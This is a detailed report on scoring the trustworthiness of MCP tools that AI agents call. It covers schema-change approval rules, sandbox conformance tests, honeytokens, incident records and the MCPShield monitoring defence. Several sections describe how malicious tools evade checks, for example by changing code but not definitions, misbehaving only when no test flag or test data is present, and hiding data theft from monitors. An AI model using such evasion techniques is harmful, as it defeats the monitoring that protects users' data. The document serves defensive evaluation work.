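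Many of the findings are also wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand and judged 56 per cent to be real. This share ranged from 93 per cent for dependencies without a fixed version to 17 per cent for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool's input. He checked 42 findings of each kind, although some kinds are far more common than others. Weighting each kind by the number of servers it affects raises the estimate to about 68 per cent. One person made all these judgements, so nobody could measure whether a second reviewer would agree.

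The odds ratio of 2.96 also does not show that change causes weakness. Kraishan suggests that both may come from poorly organised development. Size is another possible explanation, and he did not adjust the ratio for it. He found that servers with more code had more findings, and larger projects may release more versions and so have more chances to change.

Popularity was only a weak sign of safety. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, had almost no correlation with the number of findings. When Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age, each unit on a logarithmic scale of stars multiplied the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. A server with 1,000 stars would have about a fifth of the odds of an identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds again. Together, the visible facts in his model, including stars, age,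 size and licence, explained little of the difference between servers.

He also sorted the servers into ten equal groups by popularity. High-severity findings were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6 per cent, and least common in the top group, at 7.5 per cent. About half of the scanned servers had no stars, so the four lowest groups must consist entirely of servers with none, and the peak must come from something other than popularity. This makes it unlikely that the peak arises, as Kraishan suggests it may, because servers in the second-lowest group are visible enough for people to use but not for anyone to review. The low rate in the top group is easier to believe. The results cover coding flaws and don't measure whether a popular tool's publisher is honest.

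### The cost of asking for approval

If a client asks for approval too often, users will approve everything without reading it. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approval requests different rules would have produced. They installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared the tools in successive releases. The tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times, and 580 of those changes were backward compatible. In 412 of the 580, the new schema accepted something that the old one would have rejected.

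| When the client asks | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old calls might fail | 617 | 412 |
| The change might add authority (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps caught all 412 widenings with 645 questions, only 28 more than the compatibility rule. That is a little more than one question per update, compared with three or four for pinning the whole definition. Under every rule, the client would also have asked about 907 new tools.

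Most widenings are probably harmless. Ameur and colleagues confirmed by hand that at least 76 of them added or extended an argument that carries authority. In one release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, a tool called execute_command gained an argument that let the agent choose the command interpreter. A rule written to block dangerous commands in one interpreter may not block them in another. The researchers measured only whether authority grew, not whether any publisher meant harm.

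A method based on names flagged 84 changes as risky, all in six servers. One server for controlling mobile phones accounted for half of them because it added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. A client could further reduce the burden on users by asking a single question about such a release. The sample consisted of official reference servers and the most downloaded packages, with no remote servers, so the counts may differ elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues worry that 645 questions in 21 months would lead users to approve without thinking.

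Deciding whether one schema is wider than another is also error-prone. In an artificial test, an earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of 330 changes that widened a tool's authority. In 24 of the 27, the publisher had removed a field that was required or had a default value, which left the server to choose the value. The corrected version accepted none of the 330, and none of the 333 in a second test from the same generator.

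### Different behaviour under the same definition

All these rules fail if the publisher changes the tool's code but not its definition. The publisher of postmark-mcp did this, so his tool would have had a perfect record for schema stability on the day it began to copy email.

Honest servers also change their behaviour without changing their definitions. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran pairs of official releases and compared the results. Two releases of Reference Git, a server for managing code, had the same relevant definition, but the older one treated a certain input as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected it. An older release of DBHub, a database server, changed a database that was supposed to be read-only, and a newer one refused the same call. In both cases the newer behaviour was safer. A client that compares definitions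 can't detect the improvement, and it wouldn't detect an operator's return to the flawed version either.

Defaults cause a related problem. GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates repositories. If the agent leaves out the argument that makes a repository private, version 1.4 creates a private repository, but version 1.3 creates a public one. Kim and Kang describe an agent that forms such a call while version 1.4 is running and waits for the user's approval. If the operator returns to version 1.3 during the wait, the approved call creates a public repository, even though the call itself hasn't changed.

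One remedy is to tie each call to the version of the program the agent wrote it for. A replacement may run the call only if a prior analysis of its source code shows that the call's effects stay within what the user approved. In a test with six waiting calls, this method completed the three that remained private and blocked the three that would have become public. Pinning the exact version blocked all six. The method requires source code and a trusted record of which program is running, so it doesn't help with a closed server whose operator may be lying. A simpler precaution is for the agent to state every important argument instead of relying on defaults. When the call explicitly asked for a private repository, both versions of GitHub's server created one.

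A client can also look for hidden changes by sending a tool the same test inputs at intervals and comparing the answers. Different answers don't always mean the code has changed, since forecasts and prices change every day. *ProbeID* (2026) ran such tests for 77 days. Ten tools seemed to have drifted by the end, but the study excluded three because the test equipment had caused the apparent drift in two and a change in the tool's environment had caused it in the third. When *ProbeID* used its probes to decide whether to keep accepting the other seven, it rejected only three. Three of the four it accepted had a single recorded probe each, too few to set a meaningful threshold.

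### What a change is worth as evidence

Some trust scores are higher for interfaces that were updated recently. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a trust score for the web interfaces that agents share with one another. The system checks for changed schemas every six hours, but one part of the score is freshness, 1/(1 + d/30), where d is the number of days since the last update. Freshness falls from 1 to 0.5 after 30 days without an update. This is reasonable for predicting whether an interface still works, but it would be easy to manipulate as a measure of honesty, since a publisher could restore freshness to 1 with a trivial update.

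Tools that have never changed still need checking. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that re-auditing servers in order of their past changes would miss too many later changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text of the description and checking every server at regular intervals.

A rough calculation shows how much a change, or its absence, should move the score. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest tools, an invented figure, change their definitions to widen their authority over six months. OX Security found that 82 per cent of malicious components were already malicious in the first version it saw. Assume that tools malicious from the start make such changes as often as honest ones, and that the other 18 per cent all make one. Then 22.1 per cent of malicious tools would widen their definitions (0.82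 × 5 + 18).

The likelihood ratio of a change would be 22.1 / 5, or about 4.4, and the ratio of no change would be 77.9 / 95, or about 0.82. For a tool that started with a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, a widened definition would raise that chance to about 4.3 per cent, which is a good reason to vet the tool again but far from proof. Six months without a change would lower the chance only to about 0.8 per cent, so stability is weak evidence of honesty. Both results would be stronger if more tools turn malicious late than OX's figure implies. But it is generous to assume that every late change is visible, because some publishers change only the code.

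## Measuring whether outputs and behaviour match what was declared

To catch a publisher who changes only the code, a tester has to call the tool, check what it returns and record what it does while it runs. Output conformance is how closely a tool's output y matches its declared schema and stated function. Behaviour conformance is the extent to which its execution trace τ stays within its declared effects.

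### Three rates and their uncertainty

A tester can measure the two kinds of conformance with three checks.

| Check | A call passes if | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output fits the declared schema | The output |
| Correctness | The result matches an answer the tester has from elsewhere | An independent answer |
| Behaviour | Every effect in the trace is among the declared effects | The trace |

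For each check, the rate r is the number of calls that passed divided by n, the number of calls checked. A standard 95 per cent interval for such a rate is Wilson's, with z = 1.96:

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval stays useful when every call passes. Its lower end is then n/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of calls, so 20 passing calls support a pass rate of at least 84 per cent, and 200 support at least 98.1 per cent.

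The format check is easy to automate. Model Context Protocol added structured outputs in June 2025. The protocol's *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026) specifies that schemas follow a published standard for describing data, so a tester can use an existing validator. Many servers declare no output schema. The scorer should record their format rate as unmeasured, because a rate of 100 per cent would reward them for declaring nothing. A schema that accepts any object is almost as uninformative as having no schema.

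The tester can check correctness with a known-answer test. For example, if 12 files in a test folder contain a certain word, a file-search tool should find all 12. The tester should write new questions each time, since a dishonest publisher can store the answers to a public test.

Some answers change from hour to hour, so the tester has to compare the tool's answers with a second tool's and decide beforehand how much they may differ. One malicious server in the tests by Zhou and colleagues shifted the temperatures it reported. Comparison with a second weather service would reveal the shift, unless both took their data from the same source, but the disagreement alone wouldn't show which tool was wrong.

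For behaviour, let Ψᵢ be the effects recorded during call i and Ψ_claim the effects the tool has declared. The call passes if every recorded effect was declared (Ψᵢ ⊆ Ψ_claim). Shi and colleagues applied the same condition to a tool's source code, but here the effects are recorded while the tool runs.

### An email tool that fails only on behaviour

Suppose a tester calls send_email 200 times in a sandbox, writing to invented customers whose mailboxes the tester controls. Every output fits the schema. Two messages never arrive, and the other 198 reach the right customer with the right text. The sandbox's mail log shows that six messages also went to an address that was in neither the input nor the tool's definition.

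| Check | Calls passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 200 of 200 | 100% | 98.1–100% |
| Correctness | 198 of 200 | 99% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Behaviour | 194 of 200 | 97% | 93.6–98.6% |

The three rates average 98.7 per cent, even though the tool is stealing email. The tester then finds that the tool copied all six test messages that contained a password-reset link, and no others. Its behaviour rate of 97 per cent therefore depends entirely on how many such messages the tester happened to include.

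A tool should fail if it sends even one confirmed copy to a stranger. A reviewer has to confirm that the recipient is a stranger, because the address could belong to an archive that the publisher forgot to mention.

The interval is more useful for a tool with a clean record. If all 200 calls had passed the behaviour check, the tool could still be misbehaving on up to 1.9 per cent of calls, or about one email a day for a user who sends 50. The tester would need about 3,840 clean calls to lower that limit to one in 1,000. Even then, the interval holds only if the test calls resemble real ones and the tool behaves the same way on both.

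### What counts as declared

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives publishers only four broad hints for declaring a tool's effects, and its proposals for more detailed ones are still drafts. A tester therefore usually has to infer what a tool may do.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, did this for access to files. For each tool, they used the server's start command, the inputs that hold file paths, the description and the source code to draw a boundary around the files it should need. They regard an explicit setting or a documented working folder as strong evidence of the boundary, and a tool's name as weak evidence. They then planted a fake credential outside the boundary and ran three tests:

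- Without a sandbox, an input that points to the fake credential brings back its contents.
- In a sandbox that enforces the boundary, an ordinary input still works.
- In the same sandbox, the input from the first test no longer brings back the credential.

The second test guards against a boundary so narrow that the tool can't do its job. Huang and colleagues started with a catalogue of 21,097 servers, obtained source-code analysis results for 4,292 of them, and found possible flaws in 2,818. They confirmed 150 cases by running the tools. One was in Anthropic's Git server, where a tool for adding files to a code repository also accepted files outside it. A later call could then return the contents of those files, such as a private key. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

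These cases are evidence that the tools are insecure, not that their publishers are dishonest, because someone other than the publisher has to supply the harmful input. In 136 of the 150 cases, the proof was that the fake credential appeared in the tool's output. That test would miss a tool that sent the credential to its publisher and returned "Done". Huang and colleagues also did not measure how often their inferred boundaries were right.

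### Recording what a local tool does

When a tool runs on the tester's machine, the tester can sandbox it and log the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tried this on nine deliberately vulnerable servers and detected risks in all nine, whatever language they were written in. The set contained no safe servers, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

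The log has to cover the protocol the tool uses. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) intercepts web requests from MCP servers, including an email server. But many email programs send mail over a separate protocol, which a log of web requests would miss. To catch these messages, a tester can run a small mail server inside the sandbox and read the full list of recipients from its log.

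Getting the tool to run is often the hardest part. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) selected 100 popular MCP repositories for *MCP-SandboxScan* and could resolve 91 for testing. They completed a basic scan of 35. Of the other 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start and six failed during a call or timed out. Any behaviour rate from such a study describes only tools that start easily, without needing passwords or special settings.

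In a second pass, Tan and colleagues chose tools that looked safe to call, generated inputs for them and watched for network activity. They compared the results for 33 repositories with what the tools' descriptions implied.

| Network access | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Declared and observed | 5 |
| Declared but not observed | 14 |
| Observed but not declared | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

The share with undeclared network activity is 12 per cent, with a Wilson interval of 5 to 27 per cent. Tan and colleagues don't treat the four cases as malicious. In one, a desktop tool tried to reach an outside host that supports web browsers, which may be routine. The 14 repositories with declared but unobserved access show how little a short test exercises. For safety, the researchers also skipped tools that seemed likely to change things, so their method would probably not test send_email.

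### Marked data

A tester can also plant data solely to reveal theft. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes honeytokens, such as fake passwords or access keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any use of one is a strong sign of theft and can raise an alarm after the data has left the machine, so honeytokens are valuable when the tester can't record the trace.

Tan and colleagues put a different marker in the server's settings, in its files and in the tool's inputs to tell where leaked text came from. They searched the tools' outputs for the markers, including copies in a few simple encodings. In a controlled test with 30 programs, they found 16 of the 18 expected problems and raised no false alarms. The two they missed were in programs that imitated malware contacting its operator. Those programs left no visible sign in their output, and a careful attacker would also try to avoid leaving one.

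*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one credential at random:

Pr(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of planted credentials, m the number of real ones, and β the chance that the alarm fails. With three real credentials, nine planted ones and a 5 per cent failure rate, the chance of detection is 71 per cent. In a test sandbox with no real credentials, it rises to 95 per cent. The formula assumes that the thief cannot tell planted credentials from real ones. *PHANTOM* warns that a skilled attacker can recognise a generic fake, for instance by a user name that doesn't fit the organisation.

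If no one uses a planted key (a honeytoken), the tool may be honest, or a thief may have recognised the key or stored it for later. An unused honeytoken should therefore raise a tool's score very little.

### When the publisher runs the tool

When testing a remote tool, the tester can see its definition, output and response time, plus any activity that reaches systems the tester controls. For example, an email tool's messages arrive in test mailboxes, and a web-fetching tool's requests appear in the logs of a website the tester owns. But if the email tool also sends a copy of a message from the publisher's own mail account to an address the tester doesn't know about, the tester won't see it.

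Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, shows that probing MCP servers from outside can reveal vulnerabilities. In four rounds in July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them with a program called Corvus. He found 68 vulnerabilities that he judged worth reporting after checking them by hand. In one case, he asked a document tool to fetch an internal address where a cloud provider keeps credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address, and he concluded from the timing alone that the server had tried to connect.

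Padilla reports that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access. Some of these servers used other kinds of keys, so fewer than 91.8 per cent were open to everyone. He tested only servers he could reach without credentials, which makes the share without OAuth higher than it would be among all servers.

Corvus also checks for rug pulls. It requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or makes one tool call, and requests the list again. Deadbugz changed its descriptions only after three calls, so this check might well have missed it. The check also covers only tool definitions. Outside probing can prove that a server has certain flaws, but a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the operator copies users' data.

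The results also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) were unreachable three days later. Some may have been on laptops or test systems that came back afterwards. A scorer who files a tool's results under its web address could later apply them to a different program at that address.

### What public trust scores measure

Several websites published trust scores for MCP servers in 2026. Dominion Observatory's *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 100. Registry information, documentation and activity on GitHub account for 30 per cent. The other 70 per cent comes from the server's performance:

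- uptime, or how often the server can be reached
- latency, or how quickly it responds
- success rate, or how many calls return a valid response
- consistency, or whether its speed and response format stay the same

The email tool in the example above could score close to 100 if it had good documentation and an active repository, because copying messages doesn't have to affect any of these four factors.

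Dominion Observatory says it also tests whether a server does what it claims, but none of its four performance factors covers undeclared effects. It signs and links its records so that nobody can rewrite them undetected, but this doesn't expand what it measures.

The scores also have less evidence behind them than the formula suggests. Dominion Observatory's *State of MCP Runtime Trust 2026* (2026) reports that only 18 of the 22,561 servers in its index could be checked independently while running. Twelve days earlier, Dominion Observatory had given an ecosystem average of 64.3 out of 100. For nearly all the indexed servers, the 70 per cent of the score based on performance must come from another source or be missing. The low count reflects this index more than MCP as a whole, since Padilla confirmed 640 running servers a few weeks later.

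Rhumb, which scores the interfaces that agents use, gives 70 per cent of its score to execution and 30 per cent to how easily an agent can get access. Execution includes clear error messages, stable schemas, response times and safe retries. Rhumb says its score helps narrow the choice but does not settle whether to trust a server. It adds that a valid input schema describes the form of a call but does not limit what the call can reach. Before production use, it recommends checking that one permitted call succeeds and a similar forbidden call fails. This test resembles the sandbox tests by Huang and colleagues, and a user would learn more about a tool's authority from it than from uptime checks.

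A user can still take reliability from these scores, as one input among several.

### Tools that behave well only when tested

*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) describes how malware looks for signs that someone is analysing it. If it finds them, it may crash, stall or imitate a harmless program. A malicious tool could likewise look for signs of a test, such as an empty home folder, invented customer names or a hundred calls in one minute. Because the Model Context Protocol lets a server's list of tools depend on the caller's permissions, the server may never offer a test account the tool that real customers use.

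Running more tests helps only if the tool behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If a tool misbehaves on a random 1 per cent of calls, 200 test calls have an 87 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But if it misbehaves only when it finds real customer data, 200 calls with fake data won't trigger the misbehaviour.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) notes two general responses in computer security: testing a wider range of behaviour and removing the signs of a test. For an email tool, the tester could use realistic names and message histories, spread the calls over several weeks, and vary the content. Some messages should contain things a thief would want, such as invoices and password-reset links.

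A stronger remedy for local tools is to keep the sandbox and the logs in place during real use. A tool that behaves well whenever it detects a sandbox will then behave well all the time. If it misbehaves anyway, the user has a record. A difference between the test traces and the real ones, such as a destination that appears only with real customers, is itself a reason to suspend the tool.

### MCPShield

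MCPShield, a defence that Zhou and colleagues published in February 2026, tests tools before use and monitors them during and after each call.

Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield has a language model read each tool's definition and write mock inputs, four per tool by default, that contain no real user data. MCPShield sends these inputs to the server, and the model judges whether each output is malicious or inconsistent with the definition. If more than half of the mock calls fail, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model reviews the definitions and all the results together and makes a final decision.

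During real calls, the server runs in a sandbox that blocks all network addresses and file paths by default. The model decides which domains a call needs. MCPShield logs events such as web requests, file changes and new programs, and immediately rejects a call if an event breaks the rules. If the events are permitted but not clearly harmless, the model decides whether they are suspicious.

After five calls have set a baseline, the model reviews the server's record every three calls and compares recent behaviour with the baseline. It rates the drift from 1 to 5, and the default alarm threshold is 4. It is instructed not to treat a change alone as malicious, and to give high ratings only for risky effects or conflicts with the description. Users can also share the signatures of servers they have found to be malicious.

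Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers from six collections, with six language models. The defence rate, which is the share of malicious servers that failed to cause harm, averaged 10.05 per cent without MCPShield and 95.30 per cent with it. Both averages give equal weight to each of the 36 combinations of model and collection.

Some combinations did much worse. GPT-4o-mini stopped 72 per cent of the attacks in a collection of servers with encoded backdoors. Kimi K2 stopped 78.54 per cent of the rug pulls, and 68.75 per cent in its worst run. Rug pulls were the hardest collection overall, with about 90 per cent stopped on average.

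Zhou and colleagues write that MCPShield avoids false alarms on benign servers, but their results vary greatly between models. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying Bayes' rule to their figures, assuming, as in the earlier examples, that 1 per cent of servers are malicious.

| Model | Average defence rate | Benign servers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | Chance that a rejected server is malicious |
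|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.7% | 2.35% | 39 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 3.21% | 31 | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8% | 3.53% | 27 | 21% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 91.4% | 12.06% | 7.6 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.6% | 18.82% | 5.3 | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98.1% | 29.41% | 3.3 | 3% |

DeepSeek V3.2 has the best defence rate, but its rejections are weak evidence that a server is malicious, because it rejects far more benign servers than Gemini 3 Flash, which does nearly as well against attacks. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they appear to come from a sample of only about 17 benign servers. Five rejections out of 17 would give a confidence interval from 13 to 53 per cent. Anyone who uses MCPShield with another model would have to measure the defence and false-alarm rates again.

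MCPShield marks its mock calls with a flag the server can read, which is an obvious weakness. One collection contained a server that made hidden file changes and outside connections only when the flag was absent. MCPShield still stopped every attack in that collection with all six models. With GPT-4o-mini, the mock calls caught 38 per cent of the attacks and the sandbox caught the other 62 per cent. This supports keeping the sandbox on during real use, although these servers were also easier to detect because they added suspicious text to their outputs.

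The rug-pull results are harder to interpret. In the example that Zhou and colleagues describe, the server switches to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. On average, MCPShield rejected about 25 per cent of the rug-pull servers at the mock-call stage, 47 per cent in the sandbox and 18 per cent in the periodic reviews. A server that is still behaving well should pass the mock calls, so those calls may have triggered some of the switches, or the model may have rejected some servers for reasons unrelated to the attack. Real attackers can also wait much longer than 15 calls.

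MCPShield might also miss the hidden recipient, because the extra copy would go through the mail service's domain, which the model has to allow for the tool to work.

The first check also uses many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Mock testing used roughly 10 to 100 times as many as the server's ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues consider this manageable because the extra tokens can be spread over many later calls.

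The tests cover only servers that users host themselves. If the publisher runs the server, the remaining checks are mostly the mock calls and a review of outputs. The mock calls alone stopped about 73 per cent of the attacks, averaged over the 36 combinations. Many of the test servers had malicious text in their descriptions or outputs, where a model could read it. The email tool with the hidden recipient needs no such text, so the mock calls would probably miss it.

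## Recording incidents and tying them to the right publisher

Some malicious tools will pass every check before and during use, so people will learn what these tools do only after they cause harm. Incident history is the dated, attributed record of confirmed harm or policy breaches by a tool or its publisher. It differs from reputation, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines as the collective perception of someone's trustworthiness, drawn from ratings, reviews and referrals. Unlike most ratings, a good incident record includes evidence that other people can check.

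### One incident record

The record below describes an invented case, in which an email tool began to copy messages to a stranger.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | larkmail-mcp, a package on npm |
| Versions | 2.3.0 and 2.3.1 are malicious; 2.2.4 is the last clean version |
| Code hash | The SHA-256 hash of each malicious package |
| Publisher | The npm account "larkmail", owned by Larkmail Ltd, which has proved control of its domain |
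| Onset | 3 March 2026, when version 2.3.0 appeared |
| Discovery | 21 April 2026, by a user who read her mail server's log |
| Removal | 22 April 2026 from npm; installed copies still work |
| Evidence | The line of code that adds the recipient; mail logs from three users; a second reviewer's sandbox run |
| Severity | High: a stranger received whole messages, some with password-reset links; at least three users affected, total unknown |
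| Cause | Probably a stolen account: the release followed a login from an unknown device, and the company's own repository does not contain the line |
| Status | Confirmed; the publisher replied on 23 April and accepts the facts |

A user can use the code hash to check whether the copy on a particular machine is one of the malicious ones. A remote server gives its users no hash, so the record should list the hash as unknown and include the server's address, the dates of the bad calls and a saved copy of the tool definition.

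The publisher field should identify an account rather than a name, because names are easy to copy. An investigator who filed the postmark-mcp theft under "Postmark" would have blamed the company the attacker was imitating.

The three dates have different uses. Anyone who used larkmail-mcp after 3 March needs to change the passwords that passed through it, even if they deleted it before the discovery. For the 49 days between onset and discovery, the tool's record wrongly showed no problems. A scorer should retroactively discount the good results from that period, including any conformance tests that the malicious versions passed.

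A short list of facts describes an incident's severity more usefully than a single number, because a hospital and a hobbyist would weigh the same leak differently. Each can judge it for themselves if the record states what data leaked, who received it, how many people were affected and whether the harm is reversible.

An incident record should have separate fields for what happened and why, because the evidence for each differs. The extra line of code proves the copying, but not whether the company's owner, an employee or someone who stole the company's password wrote it. The cause field should therefore allow "probable" and "unknown", and an investigator should be able to change it without reopening the rest of the record.

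### Where incidents are recorded today

No single public database covers all the kinds of tools that agents use. The best-known list of software flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and already includes flaws in MCP software. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) cites CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-68143 as examples and describes such entries as bugs in particular implementations. It also mentions MCPSec, a project that documents real vulnerabilities in MCP software. CVE suits tools that contain mistakes, so it is a poor fit for postmark-mcp, which worked as its publisher intended.

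The Open Source Security Foundation keeps a public collection of reports on malicious packages from npm, PyPI and other repositories. The reports use a machine-readable format, OSV, that lists the affected versions, so a program can check an installation against them. The AI Incident Database covers harm involving AI systems more broadly, drawing largely on news reports. Its entries describe events, so they are useful to researchers but hard for a client to match to a particular file.

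| Kind of tool | Incident that fits existing databases | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local package | A flaw in CVE; a malicious version in a package database | When the harm began, and whether the publisher or a thief caused it |
| Remote server | A flaw in server software that other people also run | Malicious behaviour by one operator, since there is no package or version to list |
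| Skill | A malicious package that the skill installs | Harmful instructions in the skill's text, or on a web page it points to |

The largest gap in incident records is for tools that run on remote servers. The operator can misuse data for a month and then stop, leaving nothing to download and compare. Registries could fill part of this gap by publishing a record whenever they remove a tool. If a registry deletes a malicious entry without a record, new users are safe from it, but the scorer loses the best evidence against its publisher.

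### What an empty record is worth

A tool with no recorded incidents may have done no harm, or nobody may have noticed. In the notation of the earlier sections, the likelihood ratio of an empty record is

LR(empty) = (1 − D) / (1 − F)

D is the chance that a malicious tool would have an incident on record by now, and F is the chance that an honest one would, for example because of a stolen account or a false report. If F is close to zero, the ratio depends almost entirely on D. A malicious tool has an incident on record only if its harm leaves a visible sign, someone looks at the sign, and the finding reaches a database that the scorer reads. D is the product of these three chances. The invented figures below cover six months, and both tools start with a 1 per cent chance of being malicious.

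| | Popular local tool | Little-used remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| The harm leaves a sign that users can see | 80% | 20% |
| Someone looks within six months | 60% | 10% |
| The finding reaches the database | 70% | 50% |
| D | 34% | 1% |
| Chance of malice after six empty months | 0.66% | 0.99% |

Six months without a reported incident lower the popular tool's chance of being malicious by about a third but barely change the other tool's. Popularity was only a weak sign of safety in Kraishan's census, but it makes a record with no incidents more informative because more people could have noticed harm.

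The most recent weeks of any record should count least, because incidents can go undiscovered for weeks. On 20 April, the day before the discovery, larkmail-mcp still had an empty record after 48 days of theft.

People also withhold reports. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments when a trade deserved one, apparently because users feared getting one in return. Users of AI tools rarely have a rating to lose, but a company that reports a malicious tool may have to admit that it leaked its customers' messages.

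Recording searches as well as incidents lets a scorer tell whether a tool with no reported incidents has been checked. For example, an entry could state that two reviewers read version 2.2.4 and that a sandbox logged 400 calls to it. If the record contains neither incidents nor searches, the score should stay where it started.

### False accusations and appeals

An accusation can be wrong because a scanner raised a false alarm, a reviewer mistook a company's own archive address for a stranger's, or a rival made it up. Accusations should be judged by whether someone with no stake in the dispute can reproduce the finding. The number of accusers is a poor guide, since one person can open many accounts. Findings about a local package are often easy to reproduce, because anyone can download the file with the stated hash and read the code in question. Accusations against a remote server are harder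 to confirm or refute, because the main evidence may be the accuser's own logs, which the accuser could have edited, and the operator could have stopped the behaviour before anyone else checked.

A workable procedure would give every record one of four states: reported, confirmed, disputed or withdrawn. A serious report with checkable evidence can justify suspending the tool at once, because waiting risks a document theft that can't be undone, and the suspension can be lifted later. The publisher should receive the hash, the evidence and a deadline for the second review. Any appeal by the publisher should go to someone who did not make the original decision. A report without evidence can prompt a check but should not change the score.

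If an accusation fails, the database should mark the record as withdrawn, give the reason, and keep the record visible. The OSV format has a field for the withdrawal date. Other scorers may already have copied the accusation, and they need to find the correction under the same record number. Deleting the record would also hide a pattern of false reports by the same accuser.

### How far blame should pass

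The cause of an incident should decide what happens to the publisher's other tools.

| Cause | Affected version | The publisher's other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Block permanently | Suspend until someone has vetted each again |
| Stolen account | Block permanently | Check every release since the theft; restore them once the publisher has regained control |
| Flaw | Block until patched | Look for the same code |
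| User error | No change | No change, unless the tool's instructions led the user into it |

When a publisher has released one malicious tool, it is reasonable to suspect its others, because malicious tools cluster by publisher, as they did among the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. But the man behind postmark-mcp also had legitimate projects, so a malicious publisher's other tools should get a new review rather than be automatically judged malicious. A review is just as necessary when a publisher's account is stolen, even though the publisher is a victim. If Larkmail Ltd publishes 12 tools from one account, the thief could have altered all 12.

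If Larkmail Ltd sells its tool to a stranger, the tool should return to the starting score for its new publisher, because Larkmail's years of honest work are little evidence of what the stranger will do. Any bad history should stay with the tool until someone has vetted the code again and confirmed that the buyer and seller are different people. Otherwise a dishonest publisher could clear the tool's record by selling it to himself under another name.

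When a tool has access to email or passwords, its publisher's good reputation should not pass to a buyer, because the buyer who gains most from a trusted name may be a thief. The publisher can still sell the code and the customers, but the score should not transfer with them. Letting reputations transfer would have one benefit. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people who can sell their names have a reason to behave well until they leave, whereas a publisher who is about to retire and cannot sell its name has less to lose from a final theft. For these tools, that benefit seems too small to justify the risk.

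### Fresh names, and why newcomers must start low

The simplest way to escape a bad record is to open a new account. Friedman and Resnick used a game to study how this affects a community. In each round, players are paired at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but anyone can take a new name for free.

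If names were permanent, players could punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and everyone would cooperate. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers must "pay their dues" by accepting that established players will sometimes cheat them in their first round, so nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name.

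The size of the dues follows from the gain. Cheating a cooperator pays 1 point more than cooperating, so starting again has to cost at least 1 point on average. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, Friedman and Resnick's formula has established players cheat about 58 per cent of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer then earns roughly nothing in the first round, where a fair welcome would have brought 1 point. Since the veterans gain less than the newcomers lose, the average payoff per round across the whole community becomes

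1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1, compared with 1 if names were permanent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players. One tempting alternative is to trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then distrust everyone. It collapses after a single malicious act.

New publishers of AI tools, including honest ones, start with a low score, narrow permissions and extra checks until evidence accumulates. The developer of a better email tool may lose users to an older rival because the new tool is only allowed to write drafts. Users then go without the better tool for a while, and established publishers face less competition.

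New tool publishers should probably have to prove more than newcomers do in the game. A cheat in the game gains 1 point at a time, but one stolen password can be worth more than years of honest business, so a patient attacker would gladly accept a few months of low trust first. Low starting trust deters people who want to steal repeatedly, because they have to earn trust again under each new name, but it does much less against someone who needs to succeed only once.

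### Many names at once, copied names and bought ones

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent parties. A publisher could create 500 accounts that install its tool, praise it and report rivals. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines whether a network of computers can prevent this without a trusted authority, either by testing each newcomer directly or by accepting newcomers whom existing members vouch for.

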